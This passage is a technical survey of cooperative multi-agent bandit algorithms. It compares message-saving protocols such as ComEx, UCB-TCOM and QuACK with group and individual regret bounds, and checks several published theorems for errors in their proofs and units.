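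Zhu and colleagues also build a version of KL-UCB on the same averaging scheme. KL-UCB replaces the radius with a test based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how distinguishable two reward distributions are. For ten fully connected agents in the running example, the leading term is about 20 pulls of the worse option per agent, compared with 345 for the UCB1 version.

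## Deciding which rewards to share

Under nearly all the rules so far, agents send something in every round. In the running example, full sharing means a million messages, almost all of them carrying a reward from the better option. The count argument suggests most of these messages are unnecessary. A shared reward lowers group regret only if it spares some agent a suboptimal pull. In the three-event argument, an agent stops pulling a suboptimal option i after seeing enough rewards from option i, however few it has seen from the best option. Agents could therefore keep the best option's rewards to themselves without changing the leading term. They would then send only on the order of ln T messages, because upper-confidence rules pull suboptimal options only about ln T times.

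Agents do not know which option is best, so they have to guess when a reward is worth sending. In an early policy, Pankayaraj and Maithripala (2019), in *A Decentralized Communication Policy for Multi Agent Multi Armed Bandit Problems*, had each agent communicate with the agents it believed were most likely to be exploring. Madhushani and Leonard's *Dynamic Observation Strategy* (2020) lets an agent observe its neighbours only when it is exploring itself. The observer is the wrong agent to make this decision, because if it explores while its nine neighbours exploit, it collects nine rewards from the best option, which do not reduce the number of suboptimal pulls it needs. The paper's bound also shows no gain from these observations, since its leading term for each agent is the same as for a lone agent.

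### Reporting only when exploring

In *When to Call Your Neighbor?* (2021), Madhushani and Leonard let the sender decide which rewards to share. Under their protocol, ComEx (short for "communicate when exploring"), an agent runs the usual upper-confidence rule. It reports its choice and reward to its neighbours only if the option it chose did not have the highest average reward in the agent's own records before the round. Otherwise, it sends nothing because it is presumably exploiting.

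The guess can be wrong. The single agent with the unlucky start described earlier picked the worse option in rounds 3 and 4, when that option had the higher average, and the better option in round 5, when that option had the lower average. Under ComEx, this agent would share its reward from round 5 but not those from rounds 3 and 4.

For ξ ≥ 1.1, the theorem bounds group regret by

χ̄(G) · Σ_i 8(ξ + 1)σ² ln T / Δ_i + Σ_i Δ_i · Σ_a [4 + 12 ln(3(d_a + 1)) + 3 ln(d_a + 1)],

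where χ̄(G) is the clique covering number, d_a is the number of agent a's neighbours, and σ² replaces the σ that the paper prints. The leading term is the one that agents get by sharing every reward with their neighbours.

The proof repeats the clique argument, but only reported pulls count towards a clique's threshold, so it must also bound the suboptimal pulls that agents never report. The concentration step still holds because whether an agent reports is determined before its reward arrives.

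#### The unreported pulls

Suppose an agent picks option i while option i has the highest average. Madhushani and Leonard argue that one of the two estimates must then have failed by a full confidence radius. If the best option is not underestimated, then

m_i(t) ≥ m_*(t) > μ_max − C_*(t),

and they conclude that m_i(t) is at least μ_i + C_i(t). This conclusion requires C_*(t) + C_i(t) ≤ Δ_i, which nothing guarantees. In round 3 of the unlucky run, both radii are 1.177 and the gap is 0.2. The agent picks the worse option without reporting it, although neither average is off by more than 0.7. This start has probability 0.15, while the bound in the proof is zero, because two averages between 0 and 1 cannot miss by 1.177.

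The order of the bound in T survives a repair. Apart from rare failures, an agent's radius for the best option falls to half the gap after a number of rounds that does not depend on T, at most about 3,200 in the running example. From then on, an unreported pull of option i requires either an underestimate of the best option or an average for option i that is at least half the gap too high. Every such pull adds a reward to the agent's own record, whether the agent reports it or not. By Hoeffding's inequality, the expected number of pulls with an average that high is therefore at most

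Σ_s exp(−sΔ_i²/2) < 2/Δ_i²,

or 50 per agent in the example. For ten agents this adds up to 500 pulls, or 100 in regret. The pulls in the early rounds come on top, and for those the repair gives a fixed limit but not a usefully small one.

### Checking a bound's units

The leading term in the printed theorem is 8(ξ + 1)σ χ̄(G) ln T / Δ_i, but the radius and appendix lemmas in the same paper imply σ² instead of σ. The proof drops the square in its last step. *Learning Through Social Interactions and Learning to Socially Interact in Multi-Agent Learning* (Sehwag, 2023), a dissertation by the ComEx paper's first author, reprints the theorem without the square.

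Checking the units reveals this error without the appendix. Regret, Δ_i and σ all have the units of reward, so σ²/Δ_i does too, while σ/Δ_i has no units. If the running example pays in dollars, with σ = 0.5, Δ = 0.2, ξ = 3 and a complete graph, the printed leading term is 921 dollars. If the same rewards are expressed in cents, σ = 50 and Δ = 20. The agents make the same choices, and their regret in cents is 100 times the figure in dollars, but the printed term is still 921, which now means 9.21 dollars. With σ², the term scales correctly, from 461 dollars to 46,052 cents.

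For rewards between 0 and 1, the error only doubles the leading term. It is harmful when σ is above 1, because the printed term is then too small.

The theorem on the number of messages has σ/Δ_i² where it needs σ²/Δ_i². A number of messages has no units, but the printed bound changes with the units used to measure rewards. In the 2020 paper, where agents incur a fixed cost for each observation, the leading term of the total observation cost is missing two factors, the cost per observation and the number of neighbours.

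Checking units cannot verify the additive term, which has to be checked against the proof. The term contains the logarithm of d_a + 1 because the peeling starts at a count of one. An agent with no neighbours adds 17 pulls per option, and an agent with nine neighbours adds 52. For ten fully connected agents in the running example, the total is 517 pulls, or a regret of 103. If all agents also reported their opening pulls, every count would start at d_a + 1 or more, and the logarithm would drop out, as it does in the bound of Kolla and colleagues. This would require at most KM extra messages.

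Two slips in the constants roughly cancel. The proof adds up underestimates and overestimates for each agent, but the theorem includes only one of the two sums. The proof also uses 8.78 for 1/ln 1.3, which is the value for base-10 logarithms, instead of 3.81.

### Counting the messages

An agent sends a message under ComEx in two situations. It may pick a suboptimal option that does not have the highest average, and the bound on suboptimal pulls limits how often that happens. Or it may pick the best option while some other option i has a higher average. The best option can then win only because its radius is wider, so C_*(t) > C_i(t). Once the agent has seen enough rewards from the best option to make C_*(t) at most half the gap, and if it does not underestimate that option,

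m_i(t) ≥ m_*(t) > μ_max − C_*(t) ≥ μ_i + C_*(t) > μ_i + C_i(t),

which is an overestimate of option i. This is nearly the argument that failed for unreported pulls, but it works here because the choice itself guarantees which radius is wider.

With σ² restored, the expected number of messages is at most

8(ξ + 1)σ² ln T · (M/Δ_min² + χ̄(G) · Σ_i 1/Δ_i²)

plus a term that does not grow with T, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. For ten fully connected agents in the running example with ξ = 3, this comes to about 26,400 messages, under 3% of the million that full sharing requires. Most of the allowance, about 23,000 messages, is for rewards from the better option, which the protocol is meant to suppress. Each agent needs to settle for itself that this option is the better one.

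At a gap of 0.02 the formula allows more than 2.5 million messages, so it is weaker than the trivial limit of one message per agent per round.

Forwarding lowers regret but increases the number of messages. On a circle of ten agents, letting messages cross five links instead of one cuts the leading term for regret from 2,303 to 461. But nine agents then send each message (its author and the eight agents within four links), and the leading term for the number of messages rises from about 34,500 to about 228,000.

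In Madhushani and Leonard's simulations, 100 agents chose among ten options for 500 rounds on random graphs. ComEx had regret of the same order as full communication and sent far fewer messages. Madhushani and Leonard set ξ to 1.01, just outside the range their theorems cover.

### Does sharing the best option's rewards do harm?

Madhushani and Leonard (2020), in *It Doesn't Get Better and Here's Why*, state that sharing the best option's rewards is not just unnecessary but makes a group that follows an upper-confidence rule do worse. They support this with bounds on group regret of order M ln T + M ln M when agents share only the best option's rewards, and of order M ln T when they share nothing. They add that sharing everything is much better than sharing nothing, but not as good as sharing only the suboptimal options' rewards.

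A larger upper bound does not show that regret is larger, because the bound may be looser. That may be the case here, since peeling alone adds a term of order M ln M on a complete graph, whichever rewards the agents share. The ComEx bound also contains such a term. This term does not grow with T, so the two bounds have the same leading order.

The claim could still be true, however, because each extra observation of the best option narrows its radius and so lowers its upper confidence bound, which makes an agent more likely to choose a worse option. The balancing equation of Han and colleagues, which sets the upper bounds of the two options equal, roughly estimates the size of this effect. They proved it for a single agent, so applying it to a group is only a heuristic. With each agent's observation counts in the radii, it gives the following for the running example.

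| Rewards that agents share | Group's pulls of the worse option | Group regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,971 | 994 |
| Better option only | 5,489 | 1,098 |
| Both options | 549 | 110 |
| Worse option only | 497 | 99 |

This order agrees with all of Madhushani and Leonard's claims, and sharing the better option's rewards increases suboptimal pulls by about 10% in both comparisons. The effect shrinks in longer runs because the better option's confidence radius is then tiny with or without the extra rewards. After 100,000 rounds, agents that share only the better option's rewards would each make 52 more suboptimal pulls than agents that share nothing. After 10 million rounds, the difference would be about 10.

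The 2021 paper compares ComEx with full communication but leaves the question open. It claims only that their regret is of the same order, and it names its reliance on upper bounds as its main limitation.

### Communicating in rare rounds

Agents can also save messages by reporting many rewards at once. *Achieving Near-Optimal Individual Regret & Low Communications in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a selection rule like ComEx's. Its algorithm, UCB-TCOM, assumes that every agent can broadcast to all the others.

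Its selection rule uses confidence intervals instead of averages. An agent puts an interval of α√(ln t / N_i) on either side of each average and reports an option unless the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of every other option's. With α = 0 this is ComEx. With α > 1, it closes the gap in the ComEx proof. If both true means lie inside their intervals, the lower end for a suboptimal option is below μ_i, and the upper end for the best option is above μ_max. The two intervals overlap, so the agent reports the pull. An unreported suboptimal pull therefore does require a failed estimate, and the union bound shows that such failures have a finite sum. (Peeling lowers the requirement to α > 1/√2.)

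The agent then broadcasts an option's new average only when its count of reportable pulls of that option has grown by a factor β since the last broadcast. With β = 2, it broadcasts after about 2, 4, 8 and 16 reportable pulls, and so on. Agents choose using only rewards that everyone has received, so they all make the same choices and each incurs 1/M of the group's regret. ComEx gives no such guarantee for individual agents.

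For α > 1, Wang and colleagues bound group regret by

Σ_i 8β ln T / Δ_i + MK(2α² − 1)/(α² − 1).

The factor β is in the leading term because the delay grows with the number of pulls, unlike the delay of forwarded messages. When the broadcast pulls reach the threshold, the agents may already have made β times as many pulls.

The number of broadcasts about an option grows with the logarithm of its reportable pulls. Each suboptimal option is pulled on the order of ln T times, so it needs on the order of ln ln T broadcasts. The best option stops being reportable once its count is ((√2 + α)/(√2 − α))² times that of every suboptimal option (149 times for α = 1.2). For α between 1 and √2, each agent therefore makes on the order of ln ln T broadcasts per option, and the group makes on the order of MK ln ln T in total.

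At realistic horizons, most of the reduction in broadcasts comes from doubling the batches. An agent that doubled its batches without any selection would make at most 17 broadcasts per option in 100,000 rounds, since 2^17 is 131,072. This limit is of order ln T, like the ComEx bound, but lacks the factor 1/Δ², which is 25 in the running example. Even over a billion rounds, the selection rule only lowers the limit on broadcasts about the best option from 30 per agent to 19.

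The table compares the limits for ten fully connected agents in the running example. It uses α = 1.2 for UCB-TCOM and counts 17 broadcasts per option for β = 2 and 120 for β = 1.1.

| Rule | Messages, at most about | Bound on group regret |
|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | 1,000,000 | 463 |
| ComEx, ξ = 3 | 26,400 | 564, plus the missing unreported pulls |
| UCB-TCOM, β = 1.1 | 2,400 | 592 |
| UCB-TCOM, β = 2 | 340 | 1,007 |

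Comparing message counts is fair here because a ComEx message and a UCB-TCOM broadcast each contain only a few numbers. In general, a message count can mislead because it ignores message size, as Sehwag notes. Sehwag lists bits, energy and transmission time as alternative measures.

*Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, 2023) removes the growth with T. Its algorithm, DoE-bandit, replaces the upper-confidence rule with a version of successive elimination in which all agents pull the same option in each round. Each agent stores the group's average from the last exchange and fills in the rewards it has missed since with copies of its own rewards. It requests a new exchange only if the resulting estimate differs from the stored average by more than a margin proportional to the confidence radius, and it checks this only when the margin has shrunk by a fixed factor.

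The number of checks that can lead to an exchange does not depend on T. No exchange can occur while the margin is above 1, because averages of rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. By the time the margin is well below the gap, the agents have dropped the worse option, and exchanges stop when only one option is left. The margin takes about ln(1/Δ) steps to shrink from 1 to roughly the gap. A longer run widens the radius at every count, which postpones the checks without adding any. Yang and colleagues prove that the group sends on the order of MK ln(1/Δ_min) messages, with group regret of order Σ_i ln T / Δ_i split equally among the agents. Policies in which one leader does the exploring also need a number of messages that does not grow with T, but the leader bears almost all of the regret.

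## Testing a bound against lower bounds and simulations

An upper bound on group regret may be much larger than the regret itself. Comparing it with a lower bound, which gives the least regret that any sensible rule can achieve, shows how loose it can be. An upper bound that falls below the lower bound must contain an error. A simulation estimates the regret of one rule on one problem.

### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

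The lower bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 applies to consistent rules. A rule is consistent if, on every problem, its expected number of pulls of each suboptimal option grows more slowly than any positive power of T. This condition excludes an agent that always picks option 1, which has no regret when option 1 happens to be the best. For rewards of 0 or 1, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that, to leading order in T,

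E[n_i(T)] ≥ ln T / kl(μ_i, μ_max), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The function kl(p, q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two such rewards with means p and q. In the running example, kl(0.5, 0.7) = 0.0872, so a single agent has to pull the worse option about 11.513 / 0.0872 = 132 times, for a regret of 26. UCB1's threshold of 2,303 pulls corresponds to a regret of 461.

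The divergence measures how quickly an agent can tell the two rewards apart from data. If an option has mean 0.7, the chance that n of its rewards average 0.5 or less is at most exp(−0.0872n), which is 1.3% for 50 rewards and 0.001% for 132. An agent that wrongly abandons the best option may lose reward in every remaining round, so agents must reduce the chance of this mistake to about 1/T, which takes about ln T / kl observations.

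Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi make this precise by comparing the example with an altered problem in which option 2 has a mean slightly above 0.7, making it the best. Suppose that in the original problem a rule stops pulling option 2 after (1 − ε) ln T / kl pulls. The same rewards could have come from the altered problem, with a probability smaller by a factor of at most about T^(1−ε/2). The rule would then pick the wrong option in nearly all T rounds of the altered problem. Its expected number of wrong pulls there is therefore at least about T^(ε/2) times the probability that it stops early in the original problem. A consistent rule cannot make that many, so the probability of stopping early must go to zero.

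#### The bound for a group

Kolla and colleagues replace the agent's pull count in this proof with the whole group's. For any connected graph and any policy that is consistent in its total count, they find, again to leading order,

E[Σ_a n_i^a(T)] ≥ ln T / kl(μ_i, μ_max).

The lower bound does not depend on the number of agents, M. Ten agents that share their rewards need 132 pulls in total, the same as one agent, because a reward contains the same information whoever collects it. Ten agents that never communicate need about 132 each, or 1,321 in total, so sharing can reduce the leading term by at most a factor of M.

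Dubey and Pentland extend the result to agents that relay messages with delays and to general reward distributions. In place of kl they use the smallest divergence between option i's distribution and any allowed distribution with a mean above μ_max. Delays don't change the bound, because the effect of a delay that does not grow with T vanishes in the limit. They describe their lower bounds as the first for cooperative bandits, although Kolla and colleagues had published theirs in 2016. *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making* (2022) concludes from an older bound for a central controller that regret per agent is of order ln T / M, but a lower bound shows only that average regret per agent cannot be of smaller order.

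Comparing a theorem with the lower bound on group regret can reveal an error without checking the proof. For normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²), so on two options every consistent group has a regret of at least 2σ² ln T / Δ. The printed ComEx theorem has σ where σ² belongs, and its leading term on a complete graph is 8(ξ + 1)σ ln T / Δ. With ξ = 3 and σ = 30, the noise level in Landgren and colleagues' early simulations, that term is 960 ln T / Δ, which is below the lower bound of 1,800 ln T / Δ.

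#### What "asymptotic" means here

The formula ln T / kl is a lower bound only in the limit of large T, so a consistent agent can fall below it at a particular horizon. With means of 0.7 and 0.68, the divergence is 0.00094, and the formula gives 9,790 pulls of the worse option over 10,000 rounds. An agent that picks at random for those rounds and follows a good rule afterwards is consistent, but it pulls the worse option only about 5,000 times in them. The group bound also keeps M fixed while T grows, so it is the same in the limit with ln T or ln(MT), although the two give 132 and 158 pulls in the running example.

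### Narrowing the constant with KL-UCB

In the running example, the threshold for full sharing is 17.4 times the lower bound. The three-event proof accounts for a factor of 4, since UCB1's own long-run count is 576 pulls. Another factor of 4 comes from UCB1's radius, which is twice as wide as the narrowest safe one. With the narrowest safe radius, the count would be ln T / (2Δ²), or 144 pulls. The remaining 9% arises because the lower bound uses the divergence, 0.0872, in place of 2Δ² = 0.08.

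Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, deal with all three. They first show that UCB with the radius √((ln t + 3 ln ln t) / (2N_i)) makes ln T / (2Δ²) suboptimal pulls to leading order. Their own rule, KL-UCB, drops the radius altogether. The upper bound for option i is the largest q for which

N_i(t) · kl(average of option i, q) ≤ ln t + c ln ln t.

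Suppose an option has averaged 0.5 over 132 observations by the end of the run. With c = 0, KL-UCB gives it an upper bound of 0.70, while UCB1 gives it 0.92. Garivier and Cappé prove that KL-UCB with c = 3 pulls a suboptimal option at most ln T / kl times to leading order. The proof covers all rewards between 0 and 1, because rewards that are always 0 or 1 are the least concentrated for a given mean. For those rewards, this count matches the Lai–Robbins lower bound.

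At realistic horizons the lower-order terms are still large. After 100,000 rounds, 3 ln ln t adds 7.3 to a ln t of 11.5, so the option needs 216 observations instead of 132 before its upper bound falls to 0.7. Garivier and Cappé recommend c = 0 in practice, although their theorem requires c ≥ 3. They note that a similar theorem holds with 1.1 ln t on the right-hand side, which exceeds ln t + 3 ln ln t only after about 2 × 10^65 rounds. (The paper prints 2 × 10^51, which is too small for c = 3.)

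KL-UCB gains most when the means are near 0 or 1. If the two options give rewards with probabilities 0.99 and 0.79, the gap is still 0.2 and UCB1's threshold is still 2,303, but the lower bound drops to 25 pulls. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) argues from the lower bound that UCB can be far from optimal, and extends KL-UCB to other families of rewards. According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Lai had already proved that his own index attains the bound asymptotically.

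Divergence-based intervals do not guarantee the optimal constant. *Improved Multiplayer Bandit Algorithm for Bernoulli Rewards* (2026) uses them in a rule that eliminates options and obtains a constant twice the Lai–Robbins value. The paper attributes the factor of two to a fixed threshold in the elimination test.

### Why a star learns slowly

The group lower bound does not depend on the graph, whereas the upper bound for UCB-Network on a star of ten agents has a factor of 9. Either a loose proof or a poor rule could explain the gap, and Kolla and colleagues show that for large stars the cause is the rule.

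Their argument covers policies that are both non-altruistic and individually consistent. Once a non-altruistic agent has seen some constant times ln T rewards from a suboptimal option, it pulls that option only a bounded number of further times. An individually consistent agent keeps its suboptimal pulls low whatever the other agents do. UCB1 on shared rewards has both properties. According to Kolla and colleagues, so does Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data.

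Under such policies, every agent must see about ln T / kl rewards from each suboptimal option. Kolla and colleagues calculate the fewest pulls that could give every agent that many rewards, as a multiple of ln T / kl. The multiple is 1 for the complete graph, M/3 for the circle and M when no agents are linked. It is also 1 for the star, because the hub could make all 132 pulls while the outer agents watched.

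A hub that follows UCB1 stops exploring before the outer agents do, so each of them has to learn about the worse option on its own.

For two options and stars with M ≥ 2 ln T / kl, Kolla and colleagues prove that the group makes at least about

(M − 1) · ln T / kl

pulls of the worse option. In the running example the condition is M ≥ 264, and a star of 350 agents makes at least about 46,100 pulls. The proof needs only the first round to deal with the hub. Nobody has any information yet, so on average, over the two possible orders of the options, half the agents pick the worse one. The hub therefore sees about 132 of its rewards at once. After that it pulls the option a bounded number of times, and each outer agent has to produce nearly all of its own 132 observations.

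This argument has a gap because it assumes that a non-altruistic agent stops after ln T / kl observations, while the definition allows any constant times ln T. For UCB1, Kolla and colleagues show the property with the constant 8/Δ², which is 200 in the example instead of 1/kl = 11.5. With that constant, the condition on the size of the star becomes M ≥ 4,605.

### What the simulations add

Kolla and colleagues also simulated UCB-Network on stars of seven sizes, with the same two options and 100,000 rounds as the running example, and averaged the results over 100 runs. The table gives the average number of pulls of the worse option for five of those sizes. The group total follows from the two columns before it, and the last column is M − 1 times the threshold.

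| Agents | Hub | Each outer agent | Group total | Leading term of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 | 448 | 1,858 | 9,210 |
| 10 | 79 | 442 | 4,057 | 20,723 |
| 25 | 33 | 486 | 11,697 | 55,262 |
| 100 | 1 | 514 | 50,887 | 227,956 |
| 350 | 1 | 513 | 179,038 | 803,602 |

With 100 agents, the hub pulls the worse option only in its opening trial, so in practice this takes far fewer than 4,605 agents. The group total grows in proportion to the number of outer agents, M − 1, as the upper bound predicts, so the bound is loose only in its constant. The bound is 5.1 times the simulated total for ten agents and 4.5 times for 350, close to the factor of 4 that the three-event proof adds. For 350 agents, the simulated total is also 3.9 times the lower bound, which is about the factor that UCB1's wide radius adds.

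An outer agent sees its own pulls and the hub's. In every star that Kolla and colleagues simulated, the two agents' pulls of the worse option add up to between 512 and 521, so an outer agent stops exploring after about the same number of observations of that option whatever the size of the group. Han, Khamaru and Zhang's balancing equation gives nearly the same figure, 518, if the hub always picks the better option, because an outer agent then sees about twice as many rewards from that option as a lone agent does. For a lone agent, the equation gives 497. The outer agents in a large star therefore do slightly worse than they would without any links, since the hub's rewards narrow only the better option's confidence radius.

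Averages over 100 runs can miss rare runs with very high regret. Garivier and Cappé point out that the distribution of simulated regret is very skewed, because an agent occasionally abandons the best option after a bad start. Suppose one run in 1,000 adds 50,000 suboptimal pulls. This raises the expected count by 50, but a batch of 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of including such a run. The counts for outer agents are steadier than the hub's because each is an average over many agents. The hub's rise from 66 to 79 between five and ten agents may be noise.

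A simulation tests one pair of reward distributions, but the upper bound has to hold for every pair with the same gap. The proof can therefore be tight even if the simulated average is far below the bound. An average clearly above the bound would mean an error in either the theorem or the code.

### Letting the hub lead

The lower bound for the star network assumes that agents decide for themselves. Kolla and colleagues avoid it with the Follow Your Leader policy. The hub runs UCB1 on all its observations, and each outer agent picks an arm at random in round 1 and then copies the hub's previous choice.

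Each time the hub pulls the worse option, the nine outer agents do the same one round later, and the hub sees all ten rewards. It reaches the threshold after about 231 pulls of its own, when the group has made about 2,310. For a star, the bound on regret is

Σ_i 8 ln T / Δ_i + (about 4.7M) · Σ_i Δ_i,

which is 470 in the running example, compared with a leading term of 4,145 for UCB-Network. (The proof overlooks that the hub sees the copied pulls a round late. Correcting this adds at most M pulls per option, or 2 to the regret.) The leading term no longer grows with the size of the star. In simulations with 25, 100 and 350 agents, regret was much lower than under UCB-Network.

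Copying does not violate the lower bound, because a follower is not individually consistent. A follower would choose the worse option forever if its leader did. The policy therefore depends on the leader, whereas UCB-Network does not depend on any single agent in this way.

On a general graph, the leaders form a dominating set, a set of agents such that every other agent has a link to at least one of them. Each follower copies one neighbouring leader, and each leader learns from its own followers. With D as the dominating set, the leading term is

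|D| · Σ_i 8 ln T / Δ_i,

so the size of the dominating set replaces the clique covering number. The smallest dominating set is never larger than the independence number. If some agent had no link to a largest independent set, that agent could join it, and the set would not have been the largest. Follow Your Leader with the best choice of leaders therefore has a leading term at least as small as UCB-Network's. For the circle of ten agents, four leaders are enough, and the term falls from 2,303 to 1,842.

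Someone has to choose the leaders before the run, and finding a smallest dominating set is hard on large graphs. Kolla and colleagues point to fast distributed algorithms that find a dominating set within a logarithmic factor of the smallest size. They leave open how little regret a group can achieve when agents see only their neighbours' choices and rewards, and note that agents might signal to each other through the options they pick.

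#### One leader for the whole network

Relayed messages reduce the number of leaders further. In a variant of Dubey and Pentland's algorithm, some agents copy others, which gives a factor of α(G_γ), the independence number of the power graph. Madhushani and colleagues place leaders on a dominating set of the same graph and have them alternate between UCB1 and epochs of elimination. If messages can cross the whole network, one leader is enough.

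*QuACK* (Howson, Filippi and Pike-Burke, 2024) extends this to any single-agent algorithm. The leader runs the algorithm and keeps a queue of unused rewards for each option.

1. The algorithm names an option. If that option's queue contains a reward, the leader feeds it to the algorithm and asks again, without pulling anything.
2. When the algorithm names an option whose queue is empty, the leader pulls that option and sends its choice through the network.
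3. Each follower pulls the same option when the instruction arrives and sends the reward back.
4. The leader adds incoming rewards to the queues.

The algorithm receives the rewards in the order in which it asks for them, so it cannot distinguish the queues from a real bandit problem. Its regret guarantee over MT rounds therefore carries over. Writing S(MT) for that single-agent regret and d_a for the distance from agent a to the leader, Howson and colleagues prove

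R(T) ≤ S(MT) + 3 · Σ_a d_a · Σ_i Δ_i.

The second term covers instructions and rewards in transit. If the hub of a ten-agent star is the leader, the distances add up to 9 and the term is 5.4. On the circle they add up to 25 and the term is 15. With UCB1, the bound for the circle is about 569, compared with 750 for DDUCB and a leading term of 2,303 from the clique argument.

With KL-UCB, the leading term becomes Δ · ln(MT) / kl, which is 32 in the example, compared with a lower bound of 26. For a fixed group, their ratio tends to 1 as T grows. Agents on any connected graph can therefore attain the group lower bound to leading order if they relay messages and follow a leader. *An Optimal Algorithm for Multiplayer Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) also bases its exploration on KL-UCB, and reaches the corresponding constant in the model where agents that collide earn nothing.

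*Multi-Player Approaches for Dueling Bandits* (2024) applies Follow Your Leader to a problem in which each pull compares two options and reveals only the winner. It proves a group lower bound that does not depend on M and upper bounds that match it to leading order. The paper lists tight lower bounds for the terms that depend on M and K as an open problem.

### The regret of each agent

Group regret can be low even when one agent's regret is high. Wang and colleagues, who designed UCB-TCOM, give the example of a drone swarm in which one badly performing drone crashes into the others. In the simulated star of ten agents, the hub's regret is 16 and each outer agent's is 88.

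Leader policies differ in how evenly they spread regret among agents. Under Follow Your Leader, a follower pulls any option at most one more time than its leader does, so regret within each leader's set is nearly equal. When only the leader explores, it incurs almost all of the regret, and Wang and colleagues argue that such policies cannot achieve good individual regret.

#### A lower bound for the worst-placed agent

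*Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* proves that for any algorithm there are a problem, a graph and an agent for which worst-case regret is at least of order

√(KT/M) + √K.

The term √(KT/M) holds even under full sharing, where it is the group's gap-free rate divided by M. It is 141 in the running example, ignoring constants. The term √K comes from the time information needs to travel. Suppose the agents form a long line, and one of 10,000 options always gives a reward of 1 while the others always give 0. After 10 rounds, an agent has received on the order of 100 rewards, because news takes one round to pass from each agent to the next. It knows about roughly 1% of the options, so with probability about 0.99 it has not yet found the good one and has lost nearly 10 in reward, even if more agents are added to the ends of the line.

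The lower bound on group regret cannot hold for every agent individually. With at least K agents, each of the K options can have one agent that pulls it in every round, and the agent on the best option has no regret. But if ten agents have a combined long-run regret of at least 26, at least one of them must have a regret of 2.6 or more.

#### Algorithms that come close

On a complete graph, UCB-TCOM already splits the group's regret equally. On other graphs its individual bound has an additional term of order K times the diameter, the largest distance between two agents. *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* lowers the cost of distance with a simple form of successive elimination, in which agents use a reward only once it has had time to reach everyone. All agents then make identical choices, and each has a regret of order

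Σ_i ln T / (MΔ_i) + D ln K + K,

where D is now the diameter. On a circle, D is about M/2. Adding agents lowers the first term but raises the second, so the bound never falls below about the square root of Σ_i ln T / Δ_i, however large the group.

The main algorithm in the same paper, Coop-SE, does not make agents wait. Each agent eliminates options using whatever it has received, forwards rewards and eliminations to its neighbours, and also drops any option that another agent has eliminated. Its regret is of order

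Σ_i ln T / (MΔ_i) + K² + K√(ln T),

whatever the graph. In the running example, again without constants, the first term is 5.8 and the other two add up to about 11.

The proof shows that nearby agents synchronise without explicit coordination. If τ rounds pass between two consecutive eliminations by agent a, everything a has eliminated reaches any agent at most τ/4 links away within the first quarter of that stretch. If the other agent had eliminated anything more before the halfway point, agent a would have heard of it by the three-quarter point, and the stretch would have ended early. Both agents therefore choose among the same options during the second quarter, and agent a can rely on rewards from all agents within that distance.

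Other algorithms divide the options instead of the rounds. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022) describes a family in which each agent explores its own set of about K/M options for the whole run. The agent whose set contains the best option eventually identifies it and recommends it to its neighbours, who pass it on. Every agent then chooses only from its own set and the recommended option, and its long-run regret is of order (K/M) ln T / Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. This works when options far outnumber agents. For GosInE, one such algorithm, Wang and colleagues list an individual bound of order (K/M + 2) ln T, leaving out the gaps. With ten agents and 100 options, the factor K/M + 2 is 12, compared with 100 for a lone agent. With ten agents and the two options of the running example, it is 2.2, slightly worse than the lone agent's 2.

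No bound on individual regret that avoids the graph's diameter is known for upper-confidence rules on general graphs, and *Individual Regret in Cooperative Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* lists this as an open problem. Its proof relies on neighbouring agents behaving alike, as they do under successive elimination, where they cycle through the same surviving options. Under UCB, agents pull some options very rarely, and one such pull may lead two neighbours to behave differently.
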